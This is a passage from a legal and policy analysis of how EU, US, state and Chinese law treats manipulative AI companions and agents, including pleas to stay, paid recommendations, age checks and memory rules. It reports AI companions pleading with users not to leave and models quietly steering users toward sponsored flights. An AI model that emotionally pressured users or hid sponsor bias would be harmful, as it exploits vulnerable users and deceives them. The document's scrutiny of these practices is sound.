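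Many campaigners want something narrower than loyalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to make chatbot companies take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. A company could meet this ordinary duty of care and still favour its own interests in ways that don't harm anyone's health, such as selling more expensive flights.

The AI AGENT Act is the closest Congress has come to a duty of loyalty for AI agents. Its official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that Warner introduced it on 21 July, that it went to the Commerce Committee, and that it hasn't become law. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* gives the example of a shopper using Amazon's assistant, Alexa. Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa acted in the shopper's interests, not Amazon's. The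 FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules from its register. Under the June draft, it would also count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, which partly solves the problem of losses too small to sue over.

The bill still has gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction, such as when a request for "a good hotel in New York" leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The June draft also forbids conduct that benefits the agent at the user's expense, but it defines the agent as software, which has no money of its own. A court would presumably read the ban as covering the company behind the agent. The draft also applies only to agents that users authorise to deal with platforms with more than 50 million American customers. It would therefore exclude Nora's companion, which only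 talks to her, though it would often cover her shopping agent.

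## Consumer law and bans on exploiting vulnerability

Warner's bill would not cover a companion that only talks to Nora, but several older, broader laws do. Liability under them depends on whether a provider misled or pressured someone, and sometimes on how much damage that did, whether or not the provider owed the person loyalty. Suppose Nora types goodnight and the companion answers, "Please don't leave, I need you!" Many people would call that manipulative, but whether it is illegal depends on which law applies and what a regulator can prove.

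### The AI Act's two bans

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern exploitation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

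To prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator needs all three of these elements:

- **A technique.** The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distorted behaviour.** The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they take one they would not otherwise have taken. The provider need not have aimed at this, because an effect is enough.
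- **Significant harm.** The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The regulator must still prove distorted behaviour and significant harm but does not have to prove trickery, so an honest offer could break this ban if it exploited someone's poverty.

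The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these words, though they don't bind the courts. The Commission would apply "purposefully" even to a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, although the word seems to require a plan. A provider whose model learned to plead because pleading kept users talking would therefore not avoid the ban by showing that nobody had told it to. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app whose humanlike cues make users emotionally dependent and encourage addiction-like use, which could lead to harms including suicidal behaviour.

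The Commission reads "vulnerability" much more narrowly. It excludes loneliness from Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, reasoning that anyone can be lonely and that loneliness isn't specific to a social or economic situation. The ban therefore doesn't cover the weakness that companion chatbots most obviously draw on. A lonely 14-year-old could still rely on age, and perhaps a lonely 85-year-old could too. A lonely 50-year-old would have to use Article 5(1)(a) and show that the system manipulated or deceived them.

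Neither ban would stop Nora's provider from doubling her price. The provider told her honestly what it was doing, and $120 a year is probably not significant harm. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) observes that Article 5(1) was not written with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. The proposed EU KIDS Act would address these relationships directly, but only for products that minors can use.

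### Unfair commercial practices in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from 2005 and applies to almost everything businesses do to sell to consumers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a general safety net. The directive also covers companies outside the EU that target consumers there, as many AI providers do.

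Under the directive's general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, making them likely to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. One relevant factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, which could include a recent bereavement.

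This directive is much easier to use than the AI Act against small, frequent pressure, because a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. For example, traders may not tell customers that their own job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless the customer buys. An AI companion that begged Nora to renew so that it would not be deleted would be making the same appeal, although a court might hesitate to say that software has a livelihood.

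Two of the directive's terms are harder to apply to AI agents. "Transactional decision" suggests a purchase, while Nora's companion is asking her to stay ten more minutes. However, the Commission has long read the phrase to include continuing to use a service. "Average consumer" describes someone reasonably observant, which may not fit a user who is especially lonely. Regulators can judge a practice by its effect on a more vulnerable group, but the directive defines that group by infirmity, age or credulity, not loneliness.

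### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would keep its substance and apply directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

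The proposal would settle the first difficulty by stating that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. It would also improve the definition of vulnerability by recognising that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. But the misfortune or circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Nora's first months as a widow might qualify, but an ordinary bad evening probably would not. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that loneliness, exhaustion or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states from behaviour.

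A new general ban would cover interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and a blacklist of ten designs would include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If regulators accept that a chatbot's reply is part of an interface, that item might cover a companion that pleaded every time Nora said goodnight, though a single plea would be harder to fit.

The proposal takes a gentler approach to addictive features. Article 17 would require services to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. Press reports of an earlier draft, which Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) summarises, described these interactions as involving AI systems that prolong use by simulating a relationship. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to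 use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Commission considered having such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in instead. The default matters a great deal because someone attached to a needy companion is unlikely to change its settings to make it less needy, for the same reason that break reminders work poorly on them. But many adults enjoy an expressive character and would find it tiresome to unlock one feature at a time.

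The draft would also ban traders from using profiling to personalise prices in a way likely to harm someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be vulnerable. This wouldn't help Nora with her subscription, because the provider raised everyone's price. It might help her if a shop worked out from her agent's messages that she was desperate for headphones. But traders would have no duty to find out who is vulnerable, so a shop would be safest learning how much Nora will pay without finding out why.

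*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes rules that would require online cancellation to take only a few clicks and would prevent a free trial from becoming a paid plan unless the user actively accepts. These rules would make awkward forms less of an obstacle to switching, but Nora would miss her companion just as much.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It has used separate tests for the two since the 1980s.

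A statement, omission or practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do about a product. The FTC does not have to prove intent or actual injury. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, substantial injury usually means loss of money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't enough. A small loss can count if it affects many people.

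In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking. But the companies must provide information that outside researchers have mostly had to guess at.

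In January 2025, three advocacy groups filed a complaint asking the FTC to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for design that fosters emotional dependence. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it.

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false claims about what a product can do. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the agency alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service. Such cases are relatively simple because the agency can compare the advertisement with the product. It is much harder to show that an honestly described AI companion put too much pressure on a user.

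### Paid recommendations

Existing law covers hidden advertising better than any other form of exploitation. The EU's list of practices that are always unfair includes paid promotion in editorial content and paid placement in search results when the trader doesn't make the payment clear. In the United States, the FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if reasonable people would not recognise it as one, even if everything in it is true. Endorsers must also clearly disclose payments that might affect how much weight people give their advice.

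These rules fit the flight-booking experiments well. A model that brought up a sponsored flight without mentioning the sponsorship left out something most customers would want to know before paying more. An investigator could find the sponsors named in the booking site's written instructions, without needing to look inside the model.

The FTC also proposed a policy statement in July 2026 warning that companies may deceive consumers when they alter a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. If altering answers for that reason can be deceptive, it should be easier to argue that altering them to satisfy an airline is deceptive.

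A disclosure rule protects users less when a labelled advertisement still affects an AI's answer, as in Omar and colleagues' drug study. A provider could comply with the letter of the rule by showing users the label and still give biased advice. A regulator might still argue that the provider misled people by presenting the advice as independent, but it would first need to measure the bias.

### How the plea fares under each test

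The companion's message "Please don't leave, I need you!" is false and puts pressure on Nora. Each legal test makes a different part of the case difficult.

| Test | What helps the regulator | Hardest element |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation | Software with no needs claims to have one | Significant harm |
| AI Act, vulnerability | The user may be a child or very old | For a lonely adult, a vulnerability that counts; otherwise, significant harm |
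| EU directive, aggressive practice | No need to prove harm | Significant impairment of the average consumer's choice |
| FTC, deception | The claim is false and aims to change what the user does | A reasonable user would believe it |
| FTC, unfairness | The plea has little benefit to weigh against any harm | Substantial injury |

The best evidence on behaviour is De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with Jessie, in which the closest equivalent of this plea kept people for about 26 extra seconds. If the effect lasted, a nightly plea would take up about 2.6 hours of a user's time a year, and hardly anyone would call that significant harm. A regulator using the AI Act would therefore need evidence that pleas gradually deepen dependence or isolation, which existing trials haven't tested.

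Adding up losses across users helps more under American law, because the FTC can take account of small injuries to many people. If a million people received the plea on one night, they would lose about 7,200 hours between them. But the FTC usually counts money or damage to health, and a provider would reply that anyone can avoid the loss by closing the app. That reply is reasonable for a new user but weaker for someone who believes, after a year, that they would be abandoning a friend. The European Commission has been readier to count lost time, and included its value when it estimated that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year.

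The FTC's deception test avoids the problem of proving harm but raises one about what users believe. Luria observed that very few users are unaware that they are talking to software, so a provider could argue that no reasonable adult thinks the software needs them. People can respond to a plea they don't believe, so a plea can be manipulative without being clearly deceptive. The case for deception is stronger when users are children or when providers advertise their companions as having real feelings.

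The message becomes much easier to challenge if the companion sends it when Nora presses "cancel subscription", because she is then deciding about a purchase that costs her $20 a month. If the provider's records also showed that it had tested several replies and kept this one because it saved the most subscriptions, a regulator would have good evidence of both purpose and effect.

But only the provider holds those records, and the conversations are private. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) therefore recommends reversing the burden of proof, so that traders would have to show that their designs don't exploit vulnerability. This would be easier for companies that already run trials on every change than for a small developer, who would have to show that exploitation was absent from thousands of conversations.

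### Exploited weakness in contract law

Courts can also undo a deal between two people if one exploited the other's weakness. English law has two doctrines for this, and other common-law countries have similar ones.

*Undue influence* concerns how someone came to agree. If a person trusts someone and then makes a deal with them that calls for explanation, such as handing over most of their savings, the court presumes that the trusted party abused the relationship. The trusted party then has to show that the person decided freely, often by proving that the person had independent advice.

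An *unconscionable bargain* is one in which the stronger party took advantage of the other's serious weakness to get very one-sided terms. In *Cresswell v Potter* (1968), for example, a telephonist whose marriage was ending signed away her share of the family home to her husband. She had no legal advice and got only an indemnity against the mortgage debt in return.

The judge, Robert Megarry, applied an older test, which required that the seller be "poor and ignorant", that the price be considerably too low, and that she had lacked independent advice. He updated the first condition to cover people on lower incomes with less education. The telephonist's job demanded skill, but she knew little about property transactions. Once she had met all three conditions, her husband had to show that the deal was fair, just and reasonable. He couldn't, so the court set it aside.

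Nora would probably lose on the same test. She understands what a subscription is, and $20 for a service she values at $60 isn't a grossly unfair exchange. Her case would be stronger if the companion had spent a month persuading her to buy a $5,000 lifetime plan. A court could ask why a widow made such a purchase and whether anyone independent had advised her. She would still have to persuade the court that her trust in the companion amounted to trust in the company behind it. The company would be in a weak position to deny this because it sold her the companion as a confidant. However, courts developed these doctrines for relationships between people.

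American courts usually call a contract *unconscionable* only if the weaker party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other side. Companion apps sell on standard terms that nobody negotiates, which helps a user show the lack of choice. The price is harder to challenge when rivals charge half as much. These doctrines also undo only one transaction at a time, so they suit the lifetime plan much better than a million overpriced subscriptions, and they don't help a user who gives time or data instead of money.

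### Fines, lawsuits and settlements

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 over its companion app Replika. The authority found that, as of February 2023, the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no means of checking their age. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, treats age checks as the most immediate lesson for other companies. The authority did not decide whether Replika exploited people's attachment, and a company could fix its privacy notice and add age checks without changing its companion's personality.

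In May 2025, the judge in the Florida case against Character.AI and Google over a 14-year-old's suicide ruled only on whether the mother's claims could go forward, assuming her allegations were true. The judge allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. That was a setback for the industry, because a company that can call every reply protected speech has a defence against most claims.

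The later settlement also covered families who had sued in other states, and Mills counts five cases in all. A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial would, and spare them the trial. But no court decided whether the app's design contributed to the boy's death or whether the companies were at fault, and no appeals court ruled on the judge's view of free speech, so the next family to sue would have to establish all of these points itself.

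Voluntary safety measures also don't bind a company's next owner. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states' investigation had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, though an investigation is not a judgment. The states objected that the company's restrictions on minors were incomplete and voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

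General-purpose chatbots face similar claims. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT fostered psychological dependence and discussed methods of suicide with him, and rely on product liability, negligence and California's unfair competition law. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts of the conversations are accurate, a court would have to decide whether repeated referrals are enough if the chatbot also continues the conversation.

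Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, and has asked a court to stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing models without third-party guardrails. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and legislators ideas about what to prohibit, whether or not Florida wins. The orders Florida wants would change the product for every young user, while damages in a case like the Raines' would mainly compensate one family.

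## Laws on companion chatbots

Under general consumer law, a regulator usually has to show that a practice misled, pressured or harmed someone. Since 2025, legislators have also written laws specifically for companion chatbots, most of which list things a provider must do or must stop its product from doing. Suppose a 16-year-old tells her companion chatbot that she has to do her homework, and it answers, "I feel so sad when you leave." As of December 2026, neither California's nor New York's companion chatbot law bans this reply, but both states will restrict it by July 2027.

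### Laws in force, adopted laws and proposals

Twelve American states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

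California's law in force is SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). In September 2026, the governor signed a stricter law for children, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). New York's governor signed a second law, S9051B, on 28 October, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). China's rules took effect in July. The EU KIDS Act is only a draft, which the European Commission published on 17 September (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*).

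| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Limits on keeping users talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | A break reminder every three hours, for minors |
| New York's 2025 law | In force | Everyone | None |
| China's 2026 rules | In force since 15 July 2026 | Everyone | A reminder after two hours, alerts about dependence, and no obstructing exit |
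| New York S9051B | Adopted, starts 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the provider hasn't checked | No emotional appeals, flattery or simulated companionship |
| California SB 1119 | Adopted, main duties start 1 July 2027 | Minors, and everyone if the provider doesn't determine ages | Default time limits, no push notifications, no discouraging breaks |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Minors | No simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependence |

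### Disclosure and crisis protocols

All twelve states require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. SB 243 requires this only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, though users known to be minors must always get the notice. Washington's law also requires providers to stop their chatbots from expressly telling anyone that they are human. Nearly all users already know that they are talking to software, so these notices probably do little to reduce attachment.

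The twelve laws also require a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. SB 243 bars a companion from talking to users unless its provider has such a protocol, which must include referring people to a crisis service. Oregon's law requires providers to use clinical best practice to decide how to respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, a problem the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI also raises. A crisis protocol can save lives, but it doesn't apply to the much larger number of people who depend on a companion and aren't suicidal.

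### Limits on engagement and rules for minors

A teenager who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night never gets the reminder required by SB 243. Under SB 1119, which is much stricter, a companion must by default end a child's session after an hour, limit the child to two hours a day, send no push notifications and carry no memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings.

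The limits apply even if parents do nothing, which is sensible because many parents don't know how much their children use AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of French families in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly. According to parents, the figure was 26%.

SB 1119 also requires "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from, among other things, expressing romantic interest in a child, praising the child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and helping the child hide its use from parents. A companion also must not ask for purchases that it presents as necessary to keep the relationship going. This last rule comes closest to targeting exploitation itself, because it covers the provider making money from a child's attachment.

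New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features. Some are uncontroversially unsafe, such as promoting suicide or encouraging secrecy. Others cover much of what makes a chatbot feel like a companion: suggesting that it has human emotions, implying a personal relationship, making emotional appeals, flattering the user, or asking unprompted about the user's feelings. The state's attorney general helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that supported it.

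Connecticut regulates the capabilities of companion chatbots as well as their behavior. Tobey and colleagues explain that a provider there may not offer a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is "capable of" certain harmful interactions. Taken literally, this standard is very hard to meet, because a determined teenager can get a language model to produce almost anything.

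In the EU, Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would cover companion and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" and assess the risks before launch. All but the smallest companies would also have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards. A social network or game with a built-in chatbot could not switch it on automatically or push children to use it. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, points out that the Article would make legally binding some measures that the Commission already recommends in its guidelines for online platforms.

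The proposal would stop children under 15 from opening social media accounts by themselves but sets no clear minimum age for chatbots. The European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

### Leaving, and going to court

China has the clearest rule on ending a conversation with a companion chatbot. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, explains that a service must stop immediately when a user asks to end it, and that providers may not obstruct users by continuing to engage them. The rule covers adults as well as children, so Nora would have more protection from a chatbot that pleads with her to stay in Beijing than in Los Angeles, where the companion laws give an adult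 a notice and a crisis referral.

None of the California and New York texts requires a company to give notice before withdrawing a companion or changing its personality, or to let users take their history elsewhere, so GPT-4o's users would have had no claim under any of them.

The laws also differ in who can enforce them. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. S9051B leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. SB 1119 allows both public and private enforcement. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and parents can sue over some violations, but only for actual harm, meaning a financial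 loss of more than $1,000 or serious emotional distress.

SB 1119 therefore gives children many more protections than SB 243 but makes some of them harder to enforce through private lawsuits. It also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect. Its own rules for minors start six months later. Unless another provision fills the gap, during the first half of 2027 neither law will require California providers to remind children to take breaks.

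### What happens to Ella's companion

**California.** SB 243 doesn't currently restrict what the companion says about its feelings. If the provider knows Ella is a minor, it must tell her that the companion is an AI system. From July 2027, the provider must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be capable of emotion, as it does when it says "I feel so sad". One sad goodbye wouldn't necessarily break the law if the provider had tested for such claims and trained the companion not to make them.

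**New York.** From January 2027, the sentence falls under two of the twelve banned features, because it suggests that the companion has a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo describes this behaviour, with chatbots simulating sadness when young users abandon them. The ban applies even if the provider never asked Ella's age. But if the provider used a permitted method to check her age and it wrongly classified her as an adult, the companion could lawfully keep expressing sadness.

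**China.** The answer depends on whether the companion's reply obstructs the user when she tries to leave. The provider could argue that it doesn't if the companion says it is sad and the session closes, but that argument is much weaker if the companion waits for her to answer.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors under the proposed EU Kids Act, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. A regulator would still have to show that a chatbot's design was likely to create dependence. A single sad goodbye from the chatbot probably wouldn't meet that standard, but one every night might, although no trial has tested whether it creates dependence.

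New York's approach is the easiest to apply to this case because an investigator needs only the transcript. The European test could cover designs nobody has thought of yet, such as a companion that never says it is sad but always has a problem only Ella can solve. However, that test depends on a concept that researchers haven't agreed how to measure.

### How to define dependence in law

Roeingh argues that Article 14 requires providers to predict when a design will turn attachment into dependence, although the boundary is unclear and the same design may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old. A child who returns to a companion and finds comfort in it may be fine.

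Existing measures of dependence on AI give very different results. About a quarter of Kirk and colleagues' participants showed signs of dependency, while Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in most conversations but visible harm in only about one in ten. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, reported in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. These studies covered different people, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a provider allowed to choose its own measure could probably pick one that gives the result it wants.

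The word "likely" is just as hard to interpret. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations with a warm model added about one case of dependency for every 11 people. If "likely" means that a particular child will probably become dependent, an extra risk of about 9% is far too low. If it means that the design will probably make some children dependent, a product with a million young users would almost certainly qualify, because 9% of them is about 90,000 children. Kirk and colleagues studied adults, so the true rate for children could be higher or lower, but the question of which meaning applies would remain.

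The Commission could settle much of this by specifying a scale, a threshold and a length of time, and by asking large providers to compare designs in randomised trials. The Future of Life Institute, which supports the proposal, similarly asks for clearly defined and independently verified protections in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026). The Commission could instead list forbidden behaviours, as California and New York do. A list is clearer, but it needs updating as providers find new ways to hold people's attention. New York lets its attorney general add to its list by regulation.

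### Laws that catch general assistants

S9051B covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts customer service bots and some research and technical tools, but only if they can't discuss anything else. It therefore almost certainly covers ChatGPT. Five other states, including Colorado and Connecticut, cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, whether or not they build a relationship.

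Technology companies object that this will damage useful products. CCIA (2026), a trade association, called the New York bill's definitions vague and subjective and wanted it to protect only children under 13, which would exclude Ella. According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version and argued that such restrictions would hurt poorer students most, because they use AI in place of private tutors.

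The case for covering general assistants is strong, because most AI companionship happens on them and a law limited to products sold as companions would miss it. Companion users in the Elon survey were about ten times as likely to have used ChatGPT as Character.AI. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality a Phrase Defining the Next Year of AI Regulation* adds that general assistants also have the traits behind emotional dependence, such as implying emotions and flattering users.

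The industry's complaint is more convincing about what S9051B bans than about whom it covers. If Ella asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, "I prefer the second" looks like a forbidden personal opinion, while "the second is clearer" probably doesn't. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child who has confided in it that it is proud of her. A regulator could read that reply as encouragement or as illegal flattery, so a cautious provider would delete it.

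A provider would have good reason to be cautious. New York's S9051B applies to features that produce a banned reply "at any point" in an interaction, and it is unclear whether a single reply is enough for a violation. If a chatbot had 100,000 conversations a night with New York minors and gave one banned reply in 0.1% of them, it would give 100 banned replies a night. The maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a night if each one counted separately. To show that its rate was below 0.1%, the provider would need about 3,000 test conversations without a failure. California's "reasonable measures" standard is more realistic for software whose replies nobody can fully predict, although it also gives careless companies more room for excuses.

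### Age checks and privacy

Rules for minors require the provider to know which users are minors. Under S9051B, a provider can't rely on a user's own statement that they are an adult. Until it has checked a user's age, it must give that user the version for children. Providers must offer at least one way to verify age that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, with narrow exceptions.

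*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes age checks for all users because they force companies to collect more personal data. Ambrose, who works at a technology think tank, proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on each device and that apps be required to respect it. California's law is closer to this proposal than to checking every user's age, since providers must use age information from the phone's operating system or app store. A provider that doesn't want to determine ages can give all users the protections for children.

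A flag collects less data, but it fails if a parent never sets it or a child borrows someone else's phone. New York's checks would identify more children but take away more of adults' privacy. The deletion rule reduces that loss of privacy, though users have to trust companies to follow it. After the sale of Character.AI's records, some adults may reasonably prefer to use the children's version rather than upload a passport.

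### Conflicting rules on memory

There were nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures by August 2026, and Ambrose warns of a patchwork that makes compliance harder and protects children poorly. Many of the rules are consistent enough that a provider can write one disclosure and one crisis protocol that satisfy most states, but the rules on memory differ.

S9051B bars a chatbot from using a minor's personal or health information that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The ban is meant to stop chatbots from using old confidences to build intimacy, but it has no exception for safety. Brinsa relays an example from Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what it knows about the allergy to warn her.

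Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require providers to step up their response to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. If those signs appear on different days, the provider has to connect them, which New York appears to forbid for minors. California's memory limit exempts information needed for a child's safety, and the EU proposal has a similar exception. New York could resolve the conflict by adding such an exception.

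Limiting memory may not reduce dependence, since warmth mattered much more than memory in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The current evidence gives legislators more reason to regulate how a companion talks than what it remembers, although memory may matter more over a year and limiting it would still protect privacy.

A federal law could replace the differing state laws. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026, which would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications. The bill leaves more to parents than California's second law does, so a single national standard might provide weaker protection.

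### Lonely users and adults who know what they want

Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, in north-eastern China, talks to a smart speaker every day. When she forgets an answer, she can ask again without trying anyone's patience. She told Beijing Review that she feels much more at ease with it because her children can't always be there. China's rules would barely affect her, because they exclude systems built for practical tasks, and the reminder they require after two hours would be only a small nuisance.

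Other users lost much more when Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI services, suspended their customisable agents, including virtual partners and recreations of people who had died. People who had recreated a dead husband or mother presumably had to grieve again. The article describes the suspensions as a response to the rules but mentions no rule that required them. Removing a feature is cheaper than monitoring millions of users for signs of dependence, so a vague duty can lead companies to withdraw support that the law would have allowed.

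Another objection is that the state has no business protecting adults from a companion they have chosen. Ella's father may enjoy a companion that says it misses him, and he may know exactly what it is. On the evidence so far, most users like him aren't being hurt. American legislators have mostly accepted this argument and kept their strictest rules for minors, though in New York he will have to prove his age first.

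The objection is much weaker against China's rule on leaving. That rule applies only once a person has said they want to stop, so it supports the adult's own decision. So does a ban on pleading with someone who is trying to cancel a subscription. Dependence alerts are harder to defend, because the provider has to judge that an adult is too attached, and there is no agreed test for that. Even so, users can close a pop-up and carry on, which they can't do if the product is suspended. American states could therefore extend to adults the right to leave without being pressured to stay. This would restrict freedom very little, and adults could still choose how affectionate their companions are.

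### Evidence on compliance and effects

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws has reduced dependence, loneliness or time spent with companion chatbots. The suspensions in China show that the rules changed products, but not whether users are better off. Some users may have gone back to their friends, and others may have moved to a service with weaker safeguards.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires providers to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the company had become better at noticing distress. The reports won't show how many people couldn't stop talking to their companion.

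SB 1119's independent audits will cover more, including tests of whether a provider's safeguards work. But the first audits aren't due until January 2029, the public will see only a high-level summary, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers the makers of many specialist companion apps, judging by the low winning bid for Character.AI.

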